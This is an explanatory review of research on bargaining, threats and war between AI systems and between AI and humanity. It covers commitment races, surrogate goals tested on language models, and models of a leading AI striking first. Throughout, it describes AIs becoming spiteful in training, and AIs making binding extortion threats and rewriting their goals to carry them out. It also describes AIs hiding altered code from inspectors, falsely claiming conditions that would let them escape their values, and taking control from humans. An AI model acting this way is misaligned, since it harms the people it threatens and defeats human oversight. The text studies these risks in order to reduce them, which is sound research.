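Agents could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on what to do if their demands clash. Clifton suggests a series of conditional commitments, in which agents with incompatible demands bargain again under a different rule instead of fighting. But the agents might also disagree about that rule.

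### Agents that want conflict

All these causes apply when conflict is bad for both sides, but some agents might not see it that way. A purely spiteful agent wants whatever makes its rival worse off. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its rival forever than accept a settlement worse than the one it prefers. Clifton thinks such extreme cases are unlikely, but milder versions would make the ordinary causes of war more dangerous.

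In the first example, A and B each cared only about their own share, and both preferred any deal that gave A between 50 and 70 to war. Suppose each side also counts every point the other gets as a loss of half a point to itself. Only deals that give A between about 57 and 63 are then better than war for both, so the range is a third of its original width. If each hated the other's gains as much as it liked its own, the range would disappear. The physical losses from war are the same in all three cases, but the range shrinks because a spiteful agent gets some satisfaction from its enemy's losses.

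Training could produce spite without anyone intending it. Clifton points out that if developers select the AIs that do best relative to their opponents, an AI can benefit from harming itself a little to harm an opponent more. Suppose two AIs would each score 10, and one gives up a point to take three from the other. Both end up with lower scores, but the spiteful AI wins 9 to 7, so developers who keep the winner are selecting for spite.

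If the same AI faced ten opponents and took three points from one of them, it would lose 1 point while the opponents' average score fell by only 0.3. Spite therefore helps an AI most in contests between two AIs, or where only a few are close to winning. Nobody knows whether a habit learned in such a contest would carry over to real negotiations.

An AI might also learn from people to want conflict. Human negotiators often assume that anything good for the other side must be bad for them, even when both could gain. An AI that tried to infer human values from such behaviour might mistake this error for real spite and act spitefully itself. Clifton wants developers to remove training tasks that reward spite and to test AIs for behaviour that leads to conflict. People who want to avoid s-risks worry more about spite than about most other causes of conflict, because a spiteful agent may prefer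 a rival's suffering to an easy victory.

### Programs that read each other's code

AIs may have ways to avoid war that governments do not. For example, an AI might be able to show a rival its code to prove that it is sincere, while a government cannot show what its leaders are thinking.

The simplest demonstration is a prisoner's dilemma, as in RAND's model of the AI race. If both players cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Rational players who choose separately will both defect.

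In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considered what would happen if each player let a program make the decision, and that program could read the other player's program. One such program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. A player who switched to any other program would get at most 1. The pair of programs is therefore a *program equilibrium*, meaning that no player can do better by changing only their own program.

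That program is too strict to be practical, because it would defect against a copy with one extra space in the code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a more flexible kind that cooperates only if it can find a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Earlier researchers showed that two copies of such a program cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each needs a proof about the other that depends on a proof about itself. Duclaux and colleagues have checked such results with the proof-checking software Lean.

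Another solution is a program that cooperates outright 5 percent of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and does whatever the opponent would do against it. Two copies may simulate each other about 20 times before one cooperates outright, and then every program before it in the chain cooperates too. A player who always defects can occasionally exploit this program, getting 5 in 5 percent of games and 1 in the rest. But that averages 1.2, much less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

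These programs make a *conditional commitment*, a binding promise whose content depends on what the other side has bound itself to do. Such a promise could prevent the war over shifting power. B could bind itself to leave A 60 in the second round, on condition that A had bound itself not to attack. Each would be 10 points better off than if they fought.

### Revealing a secret safely

Conditional commitments do not solve the problem of private information. Sometimes agents can solve it if they are able to prove how strong they are. The strongest reveal their strength so that others will back down. The next strongest then do the same to avoid being mistaken for weaker agents, and eventually others assume that any agent that reveals nothing is weak. But this can fail if proving one's strength means revealing other information too.

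*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a strong country with a weak point in one of two places. Its rival doubts its strength and is about to demand too much. The strong country could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but they would also find the weak point.

Some invented numbers show why it might refuse. Suppose that in a surprise attack on the weak point, the rival would gain 15 and the strong country would lose 25, but the rival would lose 20 if it attacked the wrong place. Without inspections, the rival has to guess and would lose 2.5 on average, so it does not attack. After an inspection, it would know where to attack. The strong country expects 50 from an ordinary war. If it let the inspectors in and then accepted a deal worth 50, it could still lose 25 to a surprise attack, so it would rather fight.

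DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is *conditional disclosure*. An agent binds itself to reveal its secrets only if the other agent's program would reveal its own and keep to the agreed deal. Here, the rival would have to bind itself not to attack the weak point before learning where it was. Any agent that refused these terms would learn nothing and face whatever punishment the others had prepared.

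They proved that with such commitments, rational agents can reach any feasible outcome that gives each agent at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to punish it. These include outcomes where nothing is wasted, and no agent would gain by breaking away. They also designed a program that comes close to this result by sometimes cooperating at random, as in the simulation method. If the program cooperates unconditionally 1 percent of the time and the largest possible payoff is 100, an agent can gain at most about 2 points by cheating.

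The theorem does not determine which deal the agents should choose. In the first example, a deal that gives A 50 and one that gives it 70 can both be stable, and A and B will disagree about which is fair. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents*, conclude that commitment and disclosure help but are not enough, because agents can still miscoordinate. Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements are meant to limit the damage when they do.

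### Obstacles to using these tools

DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no current AI system or human institution is transparent enough, or good enough at making conditional commitments, to do all this. Clifton gives several reasons why advanced AIs might not manage it either, at least not in time.

AIs could become able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect a rival or redesign themselves to be easier to trust. Until they can, they would not be much better than humans at making peace. Even AIs that knew how to make themselves transparent might not do it if the work took months and a rival could use that time to get ahead. Both problems are most serious early in development, when power could also be shifting fastest.

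Others could last much longer. Rivals might be able to learn how willing a huge AI civilisation is to fight only by simulating it in many situations, which could take too many resources. They might also struggle to confirm that it had revealed everything relevant.

A more basic problem is proving that an AI is actually running the code it shows. It could show a rival a peaceful program while another program controlled its weapons, or keep an altered copy on hidden computers. The rules of these games prevent this by guaranteeing that each player runs the code it submitted. In the real world, someone would have to check the hardware, and failing to find other copies would not prove that none existed.

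DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of the AIs in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's full code but can send out only what both sides have agreed to reveal. If a copy tried to leak anything else, the box would delete its contents. This could protect secrets, but the rivals would still need to trust the box and know that the copies were genuine. A company or government that all the rivals trusted to run the box would have great power over them.

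Reading code seems to be the easier part. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested language models on 239 short programs that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 percent of the time when the programs had uninformative names, and 84 percent when the researchers scrambled nearly all the names in the code. Newer models would probably do better, but these were short programs written by people. A modern AI's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and a commitment may not be written down anywhere in them.

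Perfect transparency may not be necessary, though. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models to interpret an opponent's program approximately, because exact methods are very hard to use in practice. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs with only partial information about each other. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency made more cooperation possible, and programs that evolved by copying successful ones also cooperated more.

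Clifton warns that the same may not be true of the ability to make commitments, which helps with threats as well as promises. Small improvements in this ability could increase the losses from conflict before larger ones reduce them. Rivals are therefore safest if they learn to check and reveal information at least as quickly as they learn to make demands they can't back down from.

### War between AI and humanity

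Most of this theory concerns agents that are similar to one another. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) uses it to ask when AI and humanity would go to war because they failed to make a deal. He considers AIs whose goals conflict with ours, that can reason strategically and that are about as powerful as humans. In *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, Totschnig (2023) had argued that earlier writers worried about AIs carrying out their instructions in harmful ways and neglected the chance that an AI might attack us because it saw us as a threat.

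He expects humans and AIs to disagree about who would win. Test scores are a poor guide to how an AI would perform in a war, and no such war has ever happened. AIs might analyse the evidence very differently from humans, and many people may refuse to believe that AIs could be more than obedient tools. Suppose the two sides are dividing something worth 100, and war would do 10 in damage to each. If humans think they have an 80 percent chance of winning and the AIs think they have a 60 percent chance, humans expect war to be worth 70 to them and the AIs expect it to be worth 50. These add up to 120, so no division of 100 can satisfy both.

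Goldstein also expects power to shift quickly, because AIs improve as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and may learn to improve themselves. Humans would then have the same reason to strike early as A did in the two-round example. Some of the most important terms of a deal would also shift power. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker, and humans who let an AI improve itself will face a stronger opponent in the next negotiation. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since even a limited right to it would shift power a little. But a series of small, slow steps might be safer than he suggests, because large, rapid shifts are what make war rational in Powell's model.

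Goldstein fears that a war, if it began, would be hard to limit. Human enemies often rely on *focal points*, obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to respect, such as a river, a border or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. They can also protect each other's civilians on the understanding that both will do so. AIs may have no civilians or cities of their own, and their data centres may be inside our cities.

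He illustrates this with a game in which both sides get 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side does better by holding back if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Enemies with shared customs might reach that level of trust, while humans and AIs with no history of limiting wars might not.

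Goldstein's remedies follow from these causes. He wants better measurements of AI abilities, limits on how quickly they improve, and AIs that reason more like humans. He also suggests trading with AIs, giving them some legal rights, and perhaps setting aside a territory for them, such as Antarctica, to create a clear border. Some of these proposals conflict. Rights and territory give AIs more to lose in a war, but they could also make AIs stronger. Goldstein also suggests giving each AI a strong national identity so that AIs do not unite against humans, but this could make wars between countries more likely.

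*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues more optimistically that powerful agents with conflicting goals usually end up cooperating with, avoiding or ignoring each other. It bases this on examples from nature and concludes that humans and AIs should be no different. The bargaining model also predicts that most conflicts will end without war. But animal species rarely gain or lose power as quickly as an AI might, and a small chance of total war could matter more than the usual outcome.

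Peace might not protect humans either. Suppose AIs become strong enough to win 95 percent of the time, and war still costs each side 10. Fighting is then worth −5 to humans, so they would do better to surrender everything. The AIs could take permanent control without a war, and in the bargaining model this would count as an efficient deal.

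## When threats pay and how they might be defused

Carrying out a threat after the target has refused usually harms the threatener and brings no benefit. A target who knows this has little reason to give in. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that threateners can get around this by giving up their freedom to back down. AIs might become much better at that than people, which would make their threats more believable and more dangerous.

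### The arithmetic of a threat

Suppose a threatener demands 20 from a target. Carrying out the threat would leave the threatener 5 worse off and the target 200 worse off. If the target refuses, a threatener who is still free to choose will not accept a loss of 5 for nothing, so the target can safely refuse. In theory, rational agents who meet only once therefore never carry out such threats.

Clifton's research agenda describes several ways around this. A threatener who meets many targets can build a reputation by carrying out its threats. Some agents may punish others even when doing so leaves them worse off, as people do. In experiments where one person proposes how to split some money and the other can only accept or leave both with nothing, people typically reject unfair offers. AIs might pick up similar habits in training. A threatener can also make it impossible for itself to back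 down, or make backing down worse for itself than carrying out the threat.

If the threatener has bound itself to carry out the threat and the target gives in with probability *y*, the threatener's expected gain is 20y − 5(1 − y), which equals 25y − 5. The threatener therefore gains on average whenever *y* is above 0.2.

| Chance that the target gives in | Threatener's expected gain | Target's expected loss | Part of that loss from executed threats |
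|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.5 | 182 | 180 |
| 20% | 0 | 164 | 160 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 110 | 100 |
| 90% | 17.5 | 38 | 20 |
| 99% | 19.75 | 21.8 | 2 |

When 90 percent of threats succeed, the target expects to lose 38, of which 18 comes from handing over what the threatener wants and 20 from the one threat in ten that the threatener carries out. So even when threats nearly always succeed, the rare failures can account for more than half of the expected loss. People who give extreme suffering great moral weight would worry mainly about the last column.

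The harm of 200 matters to the threatener only because it makes the target more likely to give in, so a threatener has reason to look for whatever the target dreads most that it can carry out at little loss to itself. The target doesn't have to be sure that the threat is binding. It loses 20 by giving in and 200 if the threat is executed, so it is better off giving in if it thinks the chance of execution is more than 10 percent.

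### Racing to commit

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel will win, unless the other driver has just done the same. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo worries that AIs could be drawn into contests like this. He describes agents that care only about consequences as both bullies and cowards. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they will give in to any believable threat, however unfair. Each therefore gains by committing first, even if thinking longer would lead it to a wiser commitment.

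An agent can win the race to commit without committing earlier in time, as long as the other agent learns of its commitment while still free to respond. If neither learns of the other's commitment in time, both may be stuck with incompatible demands.

Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide to punish anyone who bullies them, but have slightly different ideas of what bullying is. Many years later they meet and go to war. He mentions two well-known rules for a fair deal, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solutions. These could clash, as in an invented case where two AIs are dividing 100 units of a resource and the second has no use for more than 50. Under the Nash rule, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, each gets 50. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, each gets the same fraction of the most it could use, so the first gets about 67 and the second about 33. If the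 first AI has bound itself to fight for its 67, and the second to fight anyone who takes more than 50, each will see the other as the bully.

Kokotajlo does not claim this is the likely outcome, and he considers the objection that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He replies that an AI could make a lifelong commitment simply by changing its code, and that some AIs would be harder to retaliate against than any human. A bad reputation might also matter less to an AI that doesn't expect to deal with many other powerful agents.

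*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that an agent could resist pressure by not modelling its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still hoped to stop small clashes from becoming disasters. A reader's comment on DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes a way to do this. Each side commits to a punishment that grows with the overlap between their demands, rather than to all-out war. If both demand 51 percent, each gets 47. By the same formula, each would get 20 if both demanded 60, and nothing if both demanded 67 or more. The scheme is therefore useful when the two sides nearly agree, as they might if they had similar ideas of fairness.

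DiGiovanni suggests that an AI might also avoid learning about its rival's commitments, so that the rival gains nothing by making an aggressive one. But if both AIs try this, each may make commitments without knowing what the other has committed to.

Better ways to commit would therefore help a rising power keep its promises, but they would also turn the empty threat in the example into a real one. The threatener never carries out the threat without binding commitments, but does so one time in ten with them if *y* is 0.9.

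Transparency can also either help or hurt. Clifton points out that a country that watches its rival closely may discover a doomsday device before it is finished. But a driver in a game of chicken has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can see it. The most dangerous situation may be one in which agents can commit themselves quickly but take much longer to check on each other. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Each could promise to drop its demand if the two demands turned out to be incompatible, but it might fear that a rival who knew this would demand even more.

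### An AI that rewrites its own goals

A person who makes a threat may lose the nerve to carry it out, but an AI might be able to change itself so that it wants to. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) explains when this would make sense. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. The paper argues that in some environments, a more intelligent AI would choose to change its goals.

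An AI normally has a strong reason to keep its goals. One that wants only to make paperclips, for example, will expect to make fewer if it starts wanting thumbtacks. But other agents may treat it better, or fear it more, if they can see that its goals have changed. Miller and colleagues expect an AI to change its goals if doing so would better achieve its old ones, if it cares how others deal with it, and if those others can observe at least some of the change.

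In the threat example, the threatener saves 5 points by backing down. If it gives itself a dislike of backing down that outweighs those 5 points, it will want to carry out the threat. The target can do the same. It currently prefers losing 20 to losing 200, so it would need a dislike of giving in worth more than 180 points. Either change works well against an unchanged opponent. But if both sides change before they learn about each other, the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, because each now prefers to.

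The same thing can happen in ordinary bargaining. Miller and colleagues imagine two agents who must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing. An agent that would hate to accept less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents bargaining with each other get nothing.

This argument gives some support to people who fear rivals. Miller and colleagues expect an AI that is far more powerful than everyone else to keep its original goals, since it has no one to impress or intimidate. An AI with a few powerful rivals would probably change some of its goals. In a crowd of closely matched AIs fighting to survive, an AI might lose nearly all of its original goals, possibly including good ones its makers had worked hard to give it.

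But other agents would not automatically believe an AI that said it had changed its goals. They would look for proof, because the AI could gain even more by pretending to change, or by hiding a program that later restored the old goals. An AI that can rewrite itself may also find it harder to build trust through its reputation, because it can break a promise and then say it has been repaired.

### The record of human threats

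Political scientists have counted how often some high-stakes threats work. Todd Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011) collected 210 cases of compellence, in which one state demanded something from another and threatened to use force.

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann used the data to test whether nuclear weapons help such demands succeed. Nuclear-armed states succeeded about 20 percent of the time and other states about 32 percent. After controlling for other differences between the cases, they found that nuclear states were no more likely to succeed. They think nuclear weapons are bad for compellence because such weapons are of little use for seizing territory, and because using them over an ordinary dispute would do the threatener far too much harm.

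Matthew Kroenig reached a more favourable conclusion about nuclear weapons in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He studied 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states from 20 crises and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to get what it wanted. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Kroenig compared larger arsenals with smaller ones and counted a state as winning if it successfully defended what it already had. His sample is small, and pairings from the same crisis are not independent. Both studies leave out targets that gave way before anyone made a threat, so they could underestimate how much nuclear weapons achieve.

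AIs might make threats more often than the low success rates suggest. If nuclear threats fail because nobody believes the threatener would accept the consequences of carrying them out, an AI that had bound itself to follow through would not have that problem. A target may also refuse because it expects more demands later, but an AI might be able to bind itself to make only one demand, which would make giving in more attractive.

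Human threateners can also back down after a refusal, and this has prevented a great deal of harm. If AIs made threats that succeeded 32 percent of the time, like those of the non-nuclear states, but had bound themselves to carry out any that were refused, they would carry out 68 of every 100. The success rate would probably be higher because the threats would be more believable, but it would have to be much higher before executed threats became rare.

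Clifton suggests studying ransomware, hostage-taking and extortion rackets as well as nuclear deterrence. He is unsure how much these cases can teach us about advanced AIs, but expects them to be more relevant if humans are still involved in the decisions.

### Refusing on principle

The most obvious defence is never to give in. If threateners are certain that the target will refuse, they have no reason to make a binding threat, because it would only lower their payoff by 5. This works even if the target is much weaker than they are.

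But threateners have to believe that the target will refuse, and the target suffers if they don't. Suppose 100 threateners are considering the target in the example. If it always gives in, all 100 will threaten it and it will lose 2,000 altogether. If it always refuses and five threaten it anyway, it will lose 1,000. Refusing is better for the target as long as fewer than ten test it this way. Each threatener will test it if it thinks the target is more than 20 percent likely to give in.

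In this example, a target that always refuses loses less than one that always gives in, but it suffers five executed threats instead of none. If the threatener is holding people, animals or digital minds hostage, the harm falls on them, even though they may have had no say in the target's policy. Someone who mainly wants to prevent the worst outcomes might therefore hesitate to recommend refusal, but if everyone gave in, that would reward threateners and encourage them to ask for more.

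The target also has to bind itself early enough. Once it faces a threatener who cannot back down, it loses 200 by refusing and 20 by giving in, so a target that decides case by case will be tempted to give in. This brings back the commitment race, in which the target tries to commit to refusing before the threatener commits to the threat.

Another difficulty is telling threats from fair offers. Miller and colleagues compare an opponent who will not settle for less than $80 of the $100 with a barista who won't hand over a latte for less than $3.95. Both insist on a minimum, but only the first looks like a blackmailer. An AI that defined threats too broadly would refuse ordinary trade, and could end up fighting a rival over an offer intended as fair. One that defined them too narrowly would leave threateners some threats that still worked.

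### Giving threats a harmless target

A *surrogate goal* is meant to make threats harmless when they are carried out, on the assumption that people will still make them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year.

Suppose the target hands its decisions to an AI agent built to dislike the threatener burning its own money as much as the real harm. The threatener can now threaten to burn 4.9 instead of spending 5 on harm. If the agent still gives in 90 percent of the time, the threatener expects to gain 17.51 instead of 17.5, so it slightly prefers the new threat. When the agent refuses, the threatener burns its money and the target loses nothing, so the target's expected loss falls from 38 to 18.

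A target with a surrogate goal still loses resources to extortion, but nobody carries out the real threat. The threatener is no worse off, so a surrogate goal, unlike a policy of refusal, gives it no reason to race or resist. The target also does not need to work out in advance who would win a confrontation or what a fair settlement would be.

The agent has to be very consistent. If it gives in to the money-burning threat 89 percent of the time instead of 90, the threatener expects only about 17.26 and will go back to threatening real harm. But the target now has good reason to want a more stubborn agent, because refusing no longer hurts the target. DiGiovanni suggests compensating a doubtful threatener by making the substitute threat cost much less to carry out. If it costs 2.5, the threatener will still prefer it when the agent gives in 89 percent of the time. The drawback is that a less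 costly threat is worth making more often, in this case whenever the chance of success is above 11 percent, compared with 20 percent for the original.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could treat a threat to burn money like a threat to do harm. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the substitute version, it threatens to burn the same amount of money. They measured how often a model gave in to each version.

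The researchers first tried explaining surrogate goals in the prompt. They also fine-tuned a model, or trained it further, on examples of the behaviour they wanted. A third method used three prompts. The model first decided whether a threat was aimed at the surrogate goal, then rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and finally answered the rewritten version without seeing the original. In a variation, they fine-tuned the model that did the rewriting.

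Fine-tuning and the three-prompt method worked about equally well, and both did much better than the simple prompt. The three-prompt method had the fewest side effects, because it left the model's behaviour unchanged when it found no surrogate threat. The tests for side effects included 1,216 situations where money might burn for other reasons, since an agent that tried to prevent every fire would be a nuisance.

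Two problems came up before the main tests. Some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, so the researchers changed the prompt to get more varied behaviour. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to bake pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The fine-tuned model was GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, and newer models would probably follow the instructions better. The experiment did not test whether a threatener would believe that an agent had a surrogate goal, which may be the harder problem.

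Clifton's agenda raises another problem with surrogate goals. An agent that has adopted one surrogate goal may want a second to protect the first, then a third to protect the second. Each has to be slightly more attractive to threaten than the last, so the agent could end up giving away much more than it would have with only one.

DiGiovanni thinks an AI may need to adopt its surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments. An agent that knows the threats against it are harmless has less reason to be careful and may demand too much. Surrogate goals also offer little protection against a spiteful rival, who would get no satisfaction from burning money.

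### Changing the game for everyone

Surrogate goals are one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off as before, however they would have played the original. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer set out the general theory in 2022. They considered people who let representatives play for them and cannot predict what those representatives will do. These people can still agree to a safe Pareto improvement, because it leaves none of them worse off whatever the representatives would have done.

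*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. Before playing, the two sides agree to treat their choices as tokens, which they will exchange for better outcomes using side payments and moves neither would normally make. The first number in each pair is the first player's payoff.

| What the players choose | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
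|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The new payoffs are half the old ones plus 2.5. Nobody does worse in any row, and the players' incentives stay the same. In the original game, daring gains 2 if the other player swerves and loses 10 if the other dares, so daring is the better choice when the probability that the other dares is below one-sixth. In the new game, daring gains 1 or loses 5, so the threshold is still one-sixth. If players treat games with the same structure in the same way, they will dare as often as before but suffer much less when both dare.

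The theory depends on that assumption. An AI that had learned to be careful because a crash was terrible might become less careful when it learned that a crash would mean a loss of only 2, even though the ratio of gains to losses had not changed.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider deals that involve an outsider. Take a version of Chicken in which the players together lose 18 if both dare and gain 6 in every other case. They agree that if both dare, they will carry out one of the good outcomes instead of crashing. Beforehand, they sell an outsider a contract that pays 24 if both dare. That payment would leave them as badly off as a crash, so they have the same reasons to be careful, but nothing is destroyed, and they keep the proceeds of the sale. If each dares one time in six, the contract is worth about 0.67.

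This makes little difference to the players, but it could make a very large one to anyone who would have suffered in the crash. Two AIs might replace a war with a payment without agreeing on who would have won, but they would need an outsider they trusted and a form of payment that both valued as much as what they were fighting over. The buyer also must not influence how they play.

To see how often such improvements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing side payments made improvements much more common and more valuable. It also tended to make agreeing on an improvement harder, because players could now argue over how to share the gains. Random games may not closely resemble real conflicts, so the results are better for comparing methods than for estimating how many wars AIs could avoid.

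*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) proposes *renegotiation*. Each AI keeps its original demand but adds that if the two demands clash, and the other AI has a similar rule, it will try to agree on something less destructive. DiGiovanni's research agenda gives the example of one AI that demands half the control over a future superintelligence and another that demands 80 percent and will otherwise set off a doomsday device. With renegotiation, they would still fail to agree on how to divide control, but they might agree to fight over it without the device.

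*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* explains that agents transparent enough to each other can guarantee themselves at least what they would get from the trade they like least. In the threat example, the target would lose at most the 20 it would lose by giving in, and the threatener would not have to spend the 5. They could reach this result without first agreeing on what was fair.

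An agent might still decline to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk's list of research published in 2026 summarises a post that gives three reasons. If conflict becomes less damaging, each side may demand more. An agent willing to join may also seem easier to pressure, or may reveal something about how aggressive it is. And the two sides may insist on different improvements, so they would have to bargain over which to adopt.

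One response is to make an AI's demands independent of whether its rival joins the scheme. DiGiovanni notes that this may not be enough. An AI that expects most rivals to join might demand 60 percent from everyone, even though it would have demanded only 50 percent if it had known they wouldn't. A rival that stays out then faces a higher demand, and a real war if the two clash.

The results of DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé also assume that agents commit at the same time and can verify how each other's programs would have behaved in other circumstances. Verifying this is much harder than watching what a program does. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explores a less demanding approach, in which agents make commitments that others can check afterwards. DiGiovanni adds that one of the 2024 paper's algorithms needs reworking, because it offers a fallback outcome unconditionally and so other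 agents can exploit it.

DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default but fears that early mistakes could prevent this. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when no human can be reached. Developers would have to write the exception very carefully, since an AI trying to escape its original values could falsely claim that the conditions were met.

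Few people are working on these problems. According to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the Center on Long-Term Risk held a workshop in February on how AI companies could make these improvements more likely. It then began testing whether models make commitments that would rule out the improvements. It says its research capacity in this area is very limited.

### Laws against threats

A legal system could make threats unprofitable without requiring targets to refuse. The threatener in the example expects to gain 17.5 when *y* is 0.9, so an expected penalty above 17.5 would deter it. If the authorities caught half of all threateners, the fine would have to exceed 35.

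The penalty has to apply when an agent makes the threat or binds itself to it. If the law punishes only carrying out the threat, an AI that has bound itself will go ahead and pay the fine. Clifton observes that existing laws limit some commitments. For example, a threatener usually cannot ask to be locked up if it fails to carry out its threat. A similar law for AIs might forbid commitments to cause harm and let inspectors look for them in the AIs' code. The inspectors, like rival AIs, could not be sure they had found every copy.

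A government can also try to stop targets from paying. In 1991, Italy passed a law that froze the assets of kidnapping victims' families. Kidnappings for ransom became rare in the following years, although they had already fallen a long way from their peak in the 1970s. Freezing assets can work better than a fine, because a target that expects 200 in harm from refusing would still do better to pay unless the fine exceeded 180. If threateners test the law, their victims suffer the harm, as they would under any policy of refusal.

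Lawmakers might not be able to predict how AIs would behave under new rules. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) illustrates this problem with an example in which someone must choose between letting Alice and Bob play Chicken and giving each of them $5. Which option is better for Alice and Bob depends on how they would play. The paper extends safe Pareto improvements to such choices, so that someone designing rules can sometimes show that one set is better than another without predicting how people will act under either.

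Deciding which threats to ban would also be difficult. Rivals may need deterrence to enforce a treaty, and a law is itself a threat to punish people who break it, so a ban on every threat would remove some of the means of keeping the peace. A narrower law could forbid only threats to cause harm that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in causing. But courts would have to judge what an AI would have done otherwise, and a threatener could claim that it had wanted to cause the harm all along.

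Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that any legal system could reliably prevent value-destroying threats. That doubt is even stronger when the threateners are states or AIs as powerful as the law's enforcers, because a court cannot easily fine a nuclear power as it would a company. Rivals could agree to punish threateners together, and each would gain from there being fewer threats. But even when someone else was the victim, each would have to risk confronting a threatener who might be bound to carry out its threat.

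## Whether a balance between AI systems would last

Rival AI systems can hold one another back only while several remain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein want many AIs because a tenth of them might be aligned, but having many doesn't help if the first powerful AI defeats the rest before they are ready. A balance that survived this first danger could still break down later, or it could last without limiting the worst outcomes.

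### A head start and a first strike

The *Lag-Attack-Defence model* of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein has two AIs, a leader and a follower. An attack means any action that permanently takes away a rival's power unless the rival has already put up a defence. The model uses four lengths of time:

- Takeoff time (*T*) runs from an AI's creation until it is pursuing its goals freely and can plan an attack or a defence.
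- Lag (*L*) is how much later the follower's takeoff begins.
- Attack time (*A*) is how long it takes to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (*D*) is how long it takes to plan and complete a defence.

The leader can attack after T + A, and the follower is safe after L + T + D. Takeoff time is the same for both AIs, so it cancels out. The leader therefore ends up alone if:

A < L + D

A lag can ruin the follower even when defending is quicker than attacking. If an attack takes ten days and a defence takes eight, a follower that starts three days late finishes its defence a day too late.

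Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work out two cases, in which each length of time varies around an average.

| Average lag | Average attack time | Average defence time | Chance that the leader ends up alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | Almost 100% |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | About 0.3% |

The 0.3 percent figure depends on knowing these times very precisely. On average, the attack in that case takes 12 units longer than the lag and the defence together, and the standard deviations are only between 1 and 3. Doubling the standard deviations of the lag and the attack time would raise the leader's chance to about 8 percent. Nobody can predict anywhere near that accurately how long an attack by a future AI would take.

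A rougher method uses only the order of the three times. The leader is certain to win if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time. Someone who expects a lag of months, but attacks and defences that take days, might put the chance that at least one of these conditions holds at 92 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that both are fairly likely. So although they prefer a world of many AIs, their model gives reasons to doubt that one would come about by default.

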